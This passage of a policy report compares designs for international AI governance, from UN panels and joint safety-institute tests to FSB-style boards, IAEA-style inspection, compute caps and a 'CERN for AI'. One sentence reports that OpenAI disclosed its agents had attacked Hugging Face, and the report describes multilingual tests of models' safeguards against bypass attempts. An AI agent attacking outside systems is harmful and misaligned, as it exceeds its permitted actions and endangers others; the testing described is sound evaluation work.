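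- a formal way to bring the panel's evidence into the dialogue before its next meeting, in May 2027
- a common baseline for safety, based on human rights law and on existing texts such as the OECD principles and the Seoul commitments
- a trust fund, like the IPCC's, to help poorer governments and researchers attend
- a few "regulatory sandboxes", in which regulators from several countries try out rules together.

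The UN could set up the first and third fairly cheaply. The baseline would be harder, because the existing texts are vague where governments disagree. The Seoul commitments, for example, let each company decide which risks are intolerable. A common baseline would have to either keep that freedom, and so add little, or replace it with a standard that all governments accept. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also think developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, which someone would have to choose.

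António Guterres has since made a similar request. On 24 November he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, Xinhua reported. The day before, in Bridgetown, he said he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua. Countries could find it easier to start with reporting near misses than with thresholds, since a government can report a near miss without accepting a limit on its companies.

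Critics argue that such large meetings are slow and produce only what the least willing member will accept. For example, according to Nabil, five countries, including India and Russia, voted against even a non-binding UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and eight abstained. Nabil therefore proposes that existing UN agencies each deal with AI in their own field, and concentrate on voluntary frameworks and help for poorer countries. This would avoid a long fight over a new agency. But no existing UN agency is responsible for testing frontier models, so the largest risks could go unaddressed.

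### Joint tests by the safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has a narrower purpose. Nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

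The network's first three joint exercises mainly tested the tests.

| Date | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models | Safeguards in ten languages |
| Mid-2025 | Open-weight and closed models | AI agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or attack computers |

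American, British and Singaporean testers ran the first exercise and found that small differences in method could change the results. For the second, nine members used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on five subjects: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. People and AI models both graded the answers, and the AI grades did not always match the human ones. The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. The third exercise used public sets of tasks, and the testers again concentrated on method instead of ranking the models. The United States did not take part in the second or third exercise.

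Even two experienced laboratories can reach different conclusions about the same model. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The Americans gave it 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 32.5% of them, one challenge fewer than the best comparison model, which solved 35%. The British used 47 challenges, most of them private. The new model solved 36% of those at the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity, while the best comparison model solved 29%.

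Chance explains some of these differences. Suppose a model can solve half of the tasks in a large pool, and two laboratories each test it on 40 tasks picked at random. Their results will differ by at least ten percentage points more than a third of the time, even if they do everything else identically.

The rules of a test can change a model's result. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Laboratories may also differ in the tools, time and computing power they give an agent, and in how they grade partial answers. If an agreement required extra safeguards for any model that solved half of a set of tasks, whether a developer had to add them could depend on which laboratory ran the test.

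A common evaluation method would let governments trust each other's results, but they would still have to decide what score is too dangerous. The Paris Call's promise of common evaluation leaves that decision to national authorities. Most of the institutes also cannot compel companies to let them test models before release, so they depend largely on companies agreeing to it.

China is not a member of the network, although Chinese researchers have formed a counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Joint work on methods may still be possible. *International AI Institutions* cites research by Nora von Ingersleben, who found that American and Chinese experts readily cooperate on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. Some tests would be too sensitive to share, such as those that check whether a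 model can help with biological weapons, because an attacker could learn something from the questions.

### How the Financial Stability Board coordinates

Common tests would have more effect if governments also required companies to take them. Financial regulators have coordinated their national rules for financial companies through the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created in April 2009 after the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. China and the United States are members. The FSB decides by consensus, and its charter creates no legal obligations.

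The FSB's rules take effect through national law. In 2015, for example, its members agreed that the largest international banks should be able to absorb heavy losses without a public rescue. From 2019 these banks were to hold capital and certain debts worth at least 16% of their risk-adjusted assets, rising to 18% from 2022. Each government then put the standard into its own law or regulations. Officials from other countries review how members carry out such standards, and the FSB publishes the results and reports them to the G20.

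Members have several reasons to comply. A bad review can worry investors, and a bank from a badly regulated country may find it harder to get permission to operate in New York or London, but neither consequence amounts to a penalty. In 2014, reviewers from the Basel Committee, a related group of bank supervisors, judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" with the international standard, but the EU kept several of its exceptions for years afterwards.

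The Financial Stability Board (2026) has begun to consider AI itself. In a letter published on 31 August, its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers that frontier models could increase the risk of cyberattacks. He asked authorities to support the safe release of these models, and financial institutions to make sure they could recover from an attack. According to Finlay, Bailey was also concerned that an attack on one weakness could spread quickly because so many institutions depend on the same few AI models and cloud providers. The board's work covers only the financial system, and bank regulators have no authority over the developers of AI models.

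### Canada's technology stability board

In mid-September 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said that a global "technology stability" body similar to the FSB would make sense. WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman* reports that he became the FSB's chair in November 2011 and later began a second three-year term. In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had already proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" that also drew on the FSB.

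Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the proposal with G20 countries on 18 September and with the G7 four days later. He said the board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He was less clear about who would take charge. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to domestic laws, including proposed rules for chatbots. He did claim a "very leading" role for Canada because it was investing C$150 million in Bengio's work on safer AI, according to paNOW's *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). Even a government that wanted common rules could show more progress on research funding.

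The proposal met American opposition that week, when President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). China was more welcoming. Carney met Xi Jinping on 17 November, and Canada's official account of the meeting recorded an agreement to strengthen cooperation. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that the account named no mechanism or timetable, although Carney had proposed ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents.

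By early December the board apparently had no founding members, budget or charter. On 3 December Solomon told reporters that countries needed to set something up very quickly, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*. He and Carney had not settled some basic questions in public:

- Would companies have to submit their models, or could they refuse?
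- Would the board run tests itself or compare results from national institutes?
- Who would decide that a model was too dangerous, and could anyone then stop its release?
- How would the board protect a company's secrets from rival governments?

### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

A board that evaluated models before release would do more than the FSB does. National supervisors inspect banks and approve their products, while the FSB helps the supervisors agree on standards and checks whether they have adopted them. A technology stability board that followed this design would leave testing to national institutes and publish reviews of each country's rules. It would need few staff and no access to company secrets. A board that tested models itself would need engineers, computing power and the developers' cooperation, and governments would probably find it much harder to agree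 on.

Financial regulators also had strong powers long before the FSB existed. A central bank could examine a bank's accounts, fine it or take away its licence. The EU has comparable powers over frontier models, but the United States does not. If the board agreed that developers must pass a common test, the American government would need a new law to require it, and the board could at most give Congress a standard to copy.

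Much of the technical work had also been done already. The Basel Committee had been writing rules for bank supervisors since the 1970s, and banks had long reported their capital in money, so officials could compare it across countries. AI safety institutes have worked together only since 2024 and are still finding out why their results differ. A technology stability board could give them a common work programme, but it could not review countries' compliance with a standard until one had been agreed.

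The largest difference may be the scale of the crisis. By April 2009 governments had spent huge sums rescuing banks, and most large economies were in recession. American leaders wanted common rules because problems in one country's banks had spread to others within days. The AI incidents of 2026 did far less damage. They alarmed many governments, but President Trump does not accept that they warrant international rules.

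The FSB's history suggests how the two could be connected. The G7 set up a smaller Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after a financial crisis in Asia. It brought regulators together but did not prevent the much larger crisis of 2008. The G20 turned it into the FSB, with more members and a stronger mandate, only after that second crisis. Canada could likewise start with willing G7 countries. The institutes' network would supply tests, and Britain's coming G20 presidency would be a chance to bring in more countries.

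## Bodies that would license, inspect, restrict or build AI jointly

Governments could ignore the advice of a scientific panel or a technology stability board. Under other proposals, an international body or its members could shut a country out of their markets, inspect it, stop its largest training runs or replace its developers with a shared project. The table lists these designs by how much power governments would give up, starting with the least.

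| Design | Who decides | What a violator faces | Whom it targets | Usual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying countries | An international board judges, and each member controls its own market | Lost trade with members | Countries that supervise their developers poorly | Civil aviation and money laundering rules |
| Inspecting states | Inspectors report, and governments choose a response | Sanctions, if governments agree on them | States that break a treaty | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
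| Limiting development | A coalition led by the main AI powers | Anything from sanctions to force | All large developers, including those outside the coalition | Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties |
| Exclusive joint project | A council of member states | Closure of the rival project | All other frontier developers | CERN, but only for the laboratory |

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert studies of such bodies, argues that governments should ask which functions AI governance needs rather than which institution to copy. Past institutions are still worth examining because each worked under conditions that AI may not share.

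### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. The idea comes partly from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but the American aviation regulator checks whether foreign authorities meet ICAO standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if its authority does not. In May 2021 the regulator downgraded Mexico, whose airlines then could not add American routes until September 2023. China and the EU have related rules.

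The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, does something similar for money laundering. It examines a country's laws and judges whether they work, using 11 expected outcomes. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks warier of customers from those countries. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. The FATF has this effect without a founding treaty or the power to impose fines.

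Under the AI version, a certified country would have to license the training of large models, the companies that train them and the data centres they use. Trager and colleagues suggest initial thresholds of 10²⁴ operations for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. The model threshold would now cover many small developers, since 1,000 of the chips in the earlier sample rule could reach it in 29 days, but Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust it. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips.

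Suppose a country called Norland has one large AI developer, which earns $4 billion a year in member countries. Norland has passed the required laws, but auditors find that its regulator has eight employees, has never refused a licence, and did not know that a data centre with 5,000 chips was renting computing power to an unlicensed company. Norland fails the audit because the auditors judge results as well as laws, as the FATF does.

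The organization publishes its findings and gives Norland a year to improve. A competent regulator would cost $50 million a year, but Norland's government worries about slowing its developer and does nothing. The country loses its certificate, and member countries then apply their own import laws. The developer loses its $4 billion in sales, 80 times the yearly cost of the regulator. A foreign carmaker that used the developer's model to design parts has to replace it or lose the same markets.

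Norland then asks the organization to monitor its companies, a service that Trager and colleagues propose for countries with too few experts. Norland regains its certificate once its own courts punish the violations the monitors find.

International rules often go unenforced because states usually prefer to let others bear the burden of punishing a violator. Here no government would have to organize a campaign against Norland, because the trade restrictions would be a condition of certification, and a member that kept buying from Norland would risk its own certificate. Some evidence suggests that linking rules to trade works. Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others that found treaties with trade or finance provisions were the most likely to achieve their aims.

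The scheme also needs no treaty, because each member would act under its own trade law. That would avoid the long wait for ratifications, although a country like the United States would still have to pass a licensing law before it could be certified.

The threat would be much weaker against the United States. Members that shut out American AI would lose many of the leading models and perhaps their supply of advanced chips, so they would be tempted to certify the country whatever the auditors found. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the strict version of the scheme could unravel if a few large markets left. In aviation, the countries with the largest markets already had strong regulators and wanted much the same standards, because crashes are bad for every airline.

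AI is also harder to stop at a border. Officials can see which airline has landed, but anyone can use a foreign model over the internet, and a finished car shows no trace of the model that helped design it. A country that lost market access could complain to the World Trade Organization, where the countries imposing the restrictions would have to justify them, perhaps on grounds of public safety. ICAO could draw on long experience of air accidents, while governments have not yet agreed on a minimum safety standard for frontier models.

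An important advantage for developers is that their own governments would inspect them, so their secrets would stay at home. But China and the United States would each have to trust the other's regulator to report accurately on the companies it oversees. Certification therefore seems better suited to spreading rules that both countries already accept than to getting them to accept rules in the first place.

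### Inspecting states on the nuclear model

Most of the IAEA's inspection work comes from a separate agreement, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments founded the agency in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that countries did not divert its help to weapons. The treaty took effect in 1970 and obliges members without nuclear weapons to let the agency check all their nuclear material. An AI agency without such a treaty could write standards and help in emergencies, but its inspectors would have no limits agreed by governments to check against.

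The IAEA leaves punishment to governments, so its board can only report a violator to the UN Security Council. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes the case of Iran. After inspectors found that Iran had broken its obligations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and negotiations produced a deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme and allowed extensive inspections. The deal took effect in 2016, and the United States left it in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The inspectors gave governments information they could not easily get elsewhere, but the response depended on what the most powerful governments wanted.

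A permanent member of the Security Council can also protect a violator. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a similar structure, suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 for breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention. Stricter measures failed because Russia supported Syria in the Security Council. The United States and China could use their vetoes to protect themselves if they broke an AI agreement.

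Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, with help in developing it, and a promise of talks on disarmament. The five recognized nuclear powers kept their weapons and did not have to accept the same inspections. India, which never joined, has long called the arrangement discriminatory.

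An exact copy for AI would work badly. If it exempted the countries that already had frontier developers, the inspectors would examine nearly everyone except the companies that create most of the risk. If it exempted only the United States, China would have no reason to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model in this respect, because it gives all its members the same duties. It also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, which the OPCW can begin within 12 hours of giving notice. Members have apparently never used this power.

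Inspectors could become a security risk. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets, and AI secrets would be easier to carry away. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear sites in the 1990s, the IAEA began to use foreign intelligence, which it protected by letting only a few employees see it and by punishing leaks. An AI agency could do the same, but the most advanced countries would probably still withhold some of the information it needed.

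The countries most advanced in AI would want more influence over an inspection agency in return for letting it in. The IAEA reserves seats on its board for the ten countries currently most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would guarantee the United States and China seats for as long as they led, and let other countries replace them if they fell behind. But the governments with the most to hide would then be judging violations.

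### Pauses and limits on development

An inspectorate could check compliance with a simple duty to report and test models. Some proposals would have it enforce a stricter rule that stops development, either immediately or when AI reaches an agreed level of ability.

A conditional pause would begin only when a model crossed a capability threshold. For example, governments might agree that a developer must pause if its model could do most AI research without human help, and could resume only after showing that it can control the model. Governments that disagree about the risk might still accept this rule, because one that expects no model to reach the threshold for decades would expect to give up nothing by agreeing.

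The difficulty would come when a model reached the threshold, because its developer would have the most to gain by continuing and its government might dispute the result. Small differences in method can change a score, as the safety institutes found in their joint tests. A developer could also avoid the trigger by testing rarely or badly. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests a partial solution, though for a project run by the American government. The project would have to report an ability at a threshold well below the one that forces a halt, and file extra reports at regular intervals and whenever computing grows by a set factor.

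Companies have chosen to retest their models after very different amounts of growth in effective computing, a measure that also counts improvements in efficiency. In the frameworks that Hastings-Woodhouse compared, OpenAI tested again each time effective computing doubled, Anthropic when it had grown fourfold and Google DeepMind when it had grown sixfold. If it grew tenfold, OpenAI would test three times and the other two companies once each. An international rule would need a single growth factor, or a dangerous ability could appear between tests in one country while another country caught it early.

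The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, thinks governments should act without waiting for AI to reach a threshold of ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. These restrictions would last until AI development could continue without catastrophic risk. People could meanwhile keep using existing AI that is safe.

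The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023. Members could respond to a violation with trade sanctions, cyberattacks on the project or, as a last resort, force against its chips and data centres. They could also act against countries that had not joined, because a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. This departs from the usual rule that a treaty creates no duties for countries outside it. The threat of force would be credible mainly against weaker countries, since attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a far worse conflict.

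Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties are an imperfect precedent for such limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, borrowed principles from both. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the leading powers keep their weapons, while a compute cap would restrict the leaders most. Chemical companies could give up nerve gas and keep nearly all their ordinary business, whereas training more capable models is central to frontier developers' work. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

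### What the industry has asked for

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* later reported more than 1,200 signatories. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its training.

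The letter asks the American government to "support an international effort" to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). This is much less than a pause, because a government could fund such tools and never use them. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms, suggesting that the world might have to slow AI "at some point in the future" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

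Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made more detailed proposals, most of which concern companies or national law. Commentators often describe them as a single plan to slow AI.

| Proposal | Companies or national law | International |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | Asks for American government support | An effort to build tools for slowing the whole frontier |
| Amodei's first essay (September) | Outside evaluators inside each company | Common limits among democracies, then coordination with China |
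| Amodei's second essay (November) | Five principles for legislation on frontier companies | Repeats the aim of coordinating with China |
| MIRI's draft agreement | National bans that carry out the agreement | Limits on training and research |

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, defines pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical ability levels could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators the kind of access employees have. Amodei thinks companies in democracies would need government help to agree on limits, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems.

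In November, Amodei turned to American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and a way to control the pace of frontier development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that testers could block internal training as well as releases, and that the law would stop a more capable model if its safety had not improved to match. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

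The speed limit proposed by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, and that period might grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

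Even with the longer wait, the delays would add up slowly. If each wait delayed progress by its full length, it would take four models with 90-day waits, or 26 with 14-day waits, to slow a company by almost a year. The real delay would be shorter, because engineers could keep using older models during each wait. Anthropic's own wait is therefore more useful as a trial of the rule than as a way to slow AI.

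Karpf (2026) objected to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the industry should not police itself and pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A rule written by the leading company could protect its lead. The November proposals partly answer this objection by giving the power to the government. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes them as a request to Congress. But Congress would still have to decide how far to rely on the companies' advice.

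The American government can already hold back frontier models without a new law when officials see a threat to national security. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Other countries have no say in those decisions and no promise that China would hold back a similar model.

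Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that the United States could start alone, because Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to imitate and fewer advances to steal. Gan similarly argues that a follower gains less once the leader stops. The paper presents its proposals as tentative, with national rules later extended into an international agreement. Starting at home would let American regulators learn which rules work before asking China to accept them, but the United States would give up something it could have offered in exchange for Chinese restraint.

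### What "a CERN for AI" could mean

Joint research is often the most popular of these proposals, perhaps because it sounds like building something instead of forbidding it. The usual model is CERN, which European governments founded in 1954 to share equipment that no single country could afford. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, found 14 proposals and three existing projects that had used the phrase "CERN for AI". They describe at least three different projects:

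- **A shared safety laboratory** would study and test models that others build. It would require almost no loss of power.
- **A shared frontier developer** would build its own advanced models and compete with companies. Its members would have to agree on who controls the results.
- **An exclusive project** would be the only place where anyone could develop the most advanced AI. Its members would have to close or absorb their own frontier developers.

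The British think tank Chatham House makes a case for the safety laboratory. Profit-driven companies may produce too few tests, auditing tools and bias-detection datasets that everyone could use. A public laboratory could supply them, attract researchers who do not want to work for a large company and include countries that lack computing power. It could also compare models from several developers, if the developers allowed it. Giving each member one vote, as CERN does, might help prevent a single state from dominating the laboratory.

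In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues propose a similar AI Safety Project with its own computing and access to advanced models. They warn that the project could draw safety researchers away from frontier companies, where their work might have more effect. Chatham House shares this concern and adds that a laboratory without the best models would depend on companies for information and could come under their influence.

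A shared AI developer could not easily repeat CERN's success. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. That requirement is easy to accept for particle physics, but publishing a frontier model would make it available to criminals and rival armies as well as hospitals. CERN also spends only a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, while private investors put about $345 billion into AI in 2025. A shared developer with CERN's budget would probably stay far behind private companies.

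A precedent for the exclusive project is the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946 to own or control all dangerous nuclear activity in the world. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An exclusive AI project led by the United States would face a similar dispute over whether American companies had to stop before or after China accepted controls.

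Ian Hogarth, who later chaired Britain's AI safety taskforce, proposed such a project, a secure facility for research on superintelligence that he called "the Island". Wasil points out that it would work only if governments banned this research everywhere else and could detect violations. It would therefore need a treaty at least as strict as MIRI's, plus an agreement on how to run the facility.

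Hastings-Woodhouse considers a national project, in which the American government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A board of technical experts could forbid new training runs, staff could call an emergency halt, and a separate team would develop ways to verify compliance with a future international agreement. An international project could use the same safeguards. The national project would reduce competition between American companies, but China would probably see it as a reason to race harder.

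### Whether joint funding avoids the hard questions

Governments could open a shared safety laboratory without first agreeing on common rules or restricting any company, and the United States and China could each leave if they disliked the results. But the laboratory's staff would soon want to test unreleased models, and a company could refuse. Member governments would then have to compel access by law or accept whatever the companies offered.

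A shared developer would face these disputes from the start. Suppose 20 countries build a model together and one pays 40% of the cost. Under CERN's voting rule, that country would have 5% of the votes. It might demand more, and smaller members would then fear losing control of a model they had helped pay for. The members would also have to agree which country's courts could seize the computers, whether armies could use the model and whether a member that left could keep a copy.

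Despite rivalries among them, China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are jointly building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. They signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to run the reactor from 2016, but now expect research to begin in 2034. Chatham House notes that data centres are much quicker to build because engineers can add chips in stages. Fusion offers little near-term military or commercial advantage, so ITER's members have had less reason to keep secrets from each other than AI developers would.

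Some campaigners for an AI treaty consider the idea of a CERN for AI a distraction. They argue that governments would probably build another laboratory that trails the leading companies, which would do little for safety. The version that might prevent a dangerous race would require companies to stop and merge, and the campaigners think governments are unlikely to accept that. They think the main things missing are enforcement and political will, so governments should first agree on "red lines", things that AI developers must never do, and then create an inspectorate.

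This criticism is persuasive about a shared developer, since European governments have already funded joint computing and the EFAI laboratory, and neither restrains any frontier company. It is weaker against a safety laboratory, which could develop the reliable tests and compliance checks that a treaty needs and few people are working on. Having them would make a later treaty easier to negotiate. Nuclear history also does not support the campaigners' treaty-first order very well, because the IAEA existed for more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its inspectors most of their work.

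Chatham House presents the laboratory as an addition to regulation and treaties, and warns that it could prove too expensive or unnecessary. The risk of distraction is greatest if governments use the laboratory's announcement to postpone rules. They could reduce this risk by giving the laboratory a specific job, such as developing tests for an agreement already under negotiation.

### Sharing the benefits as a reason to join

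Countries without frontier developers have little to gain from inspections alone, so several proposals would offer them access to AI in return for joining. Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced AI and make it available to countries that lack it. They suggest more cautiously that this access could also persuade states to accept common rules.

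Access to an advanced model can be a stronger incentive to join an agreement than money. Barrett found that paying outsiders to join adds little, but members can withhold the model from any country that stays out or leaves. In the ten-state example, an outsider would join if staying out meant losing access worth more than 2.5, just as it would to avoid a penalty of that size.

The nuclear bargain shows the risk in this approach. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. General-purpose AI is even harder to limit to peaceful uses, since the same model can help design a vaccine or a pathogen.

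How members provide access matters because a country that receives chips can train its own models, and one that receives a copy of a model can remove its safeguards. If members ran the model in their own data centres and let the country use it over the internet, they could block dangerous requests and end the service after a violation. Ho and colleagues also point to the IAEA's fuel bank, which keeps a reserve of reactor fuel for countries whose supply fails. An AI equivalent could guarantee computing time to members, so no single supplier could cut them off for unrelated political reasons.

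Even with reliable access, some countries could not use AI well. Ho and colleagues mention poor internet connections and too few trained people, so an offer would also have to include money for networks and education. Countries could compare the offer with open-weight models, which they can already download for free and use without inspections. Members would have to provide something clearly better than those models, and the better it was, the more careful they would have to be about who received it.

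## Which states should belong, and whether one body is enough

Governments that set up international AI bodies have to decide how many states should belong to each body and how many bodies there should be. People often merge the two questions. A call for "a UN agency", for example, usually assumes both universal membership and a single authority. But other combinations are possible:

| | One main body | Several bodies |
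|---|---|---|
| A few states | One coalition of democracies for all AI questions | Separate groups for chips, testing and incidents |
| Nearly all states | One UN agency for AI | Existing UN agencies, each handling AI in its own field |

### The case for a small club

A club is a group of selected states that cooperates without waiting for universal membership. Its main advantage is speed. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, after wider talks had stalled. They opened the treaty to other countries, and more than 100 signed it within months. France and China refused to sign, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

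A club can also pick members that want similar rules, so it needs fewer vague compromises. A small club could have a lot of power over AI because advanced chips depend on companies in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Those three governments could together deny chips to a country that refused to test its models.

The World Trade Organization has both China and Taiwan as members, with Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". A UN body would struggle to include both, partly because Taiwan is not a UN member and China has kept it out of most UN bodies.

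Critics object that a club makes rules for people who never agreed to them. A treaty cannot bind outsiders, but a club that controlled chips could leave them little choice but to comply. Its members could let other states join later, although late joiners may still resent rules they did not write. In 2016 the OECD and the G20 opened their rules against corporate tax avoidance to other countries, and more than 140 countries and territories now take part. Many poorer countries still thought they had too little influence, and in 2023 they used their majority in the UN General Assembly to start work on a separate tax convention.

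### The case for including everyone

António Guterres said in Shanghai in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as Xinhua reported. His argument is that AI will affect people everywhere, so its governance should have their consent.

Universal membership would also leave fewer havens where a company could escape the rules. Few countries could host a frontier developer today, so havens are a bigger problem for the use of models than for their development. A criminal needs only one country where a company will run a dangerous open-weight model without asking questions.

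Rules may last longer if most governments help write them. A club without China would confirm China's complaint about exclusive groups and give other countries a reason to support a Chinese alternative.

Large bodies are often slow, but their speed depends on their voting rules as well as their size. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote works with nearly 200 parties, although it must include majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. An AI body could require one majority among states with frontier developers and another among the rest. But most of those developers are in the United States and China, so each of these countries might have something close to a veto.

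### What China founded in Shanghai

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is open to every state. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July, including Russia, Brazil and ten African countries. Eight more soon joined, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia. Xinhua reported that a Chinese spokesperson counted 38 founding members on 9 November.

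*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists 37 participating countries. None belongs to the G7. It cites a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half the world's land and people, although their share of the population is probably closer to 40%.

According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who reviewed the founding agreement, one of the organization's four purposes is to address AI risks together and promote safe AI, but most of its tasks concern development. It will match countries that need AI with suppliers, help with training, align technical standards and encourage open-source AI. It covers only civilian uses.

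The agreement creates two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council needs a quorum of two-thirds of the members and tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of them, a minority of the membership, could set the organization's policy even if all 26 voted.

Members will pay according to their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, perhaps adjusted for their ability to pay. The organization can also earn money from projects and accept gifts from companies and individuals, provided the Council approves the gifts and they do not distort the organization's aims. Even so, a developer could help pay for a body that coordinates standards for its own products.

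The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, two fewer than the Council of Europe's AI treaty needs. Chinese lawmakers voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and China was the first country to do so. No other ratification appears to have been announced by early December. Magliveras points out that the organization could begin work with only three members, and that two of them could meet without the third.

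WAICO appears to have no direct power over the safety of frontier models. Magliveras does not describe any right for it to inspect a laboratory, demand a model for testing or punish a member. He suggests that the organization could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty, but a member that disliked them could leave with a year's notice.

Its influence is more likely to come from training and standards. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, as well as centres for using AI, to be set up with the African Union and other regional groups. That is only 1,000 places a year for all developing countries. But officials and engineers who learn on Chinese systems may later choose Chinese standards. SESEC considers it an open question whether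 members will actually choose them.

### The coalition proposed at Evian

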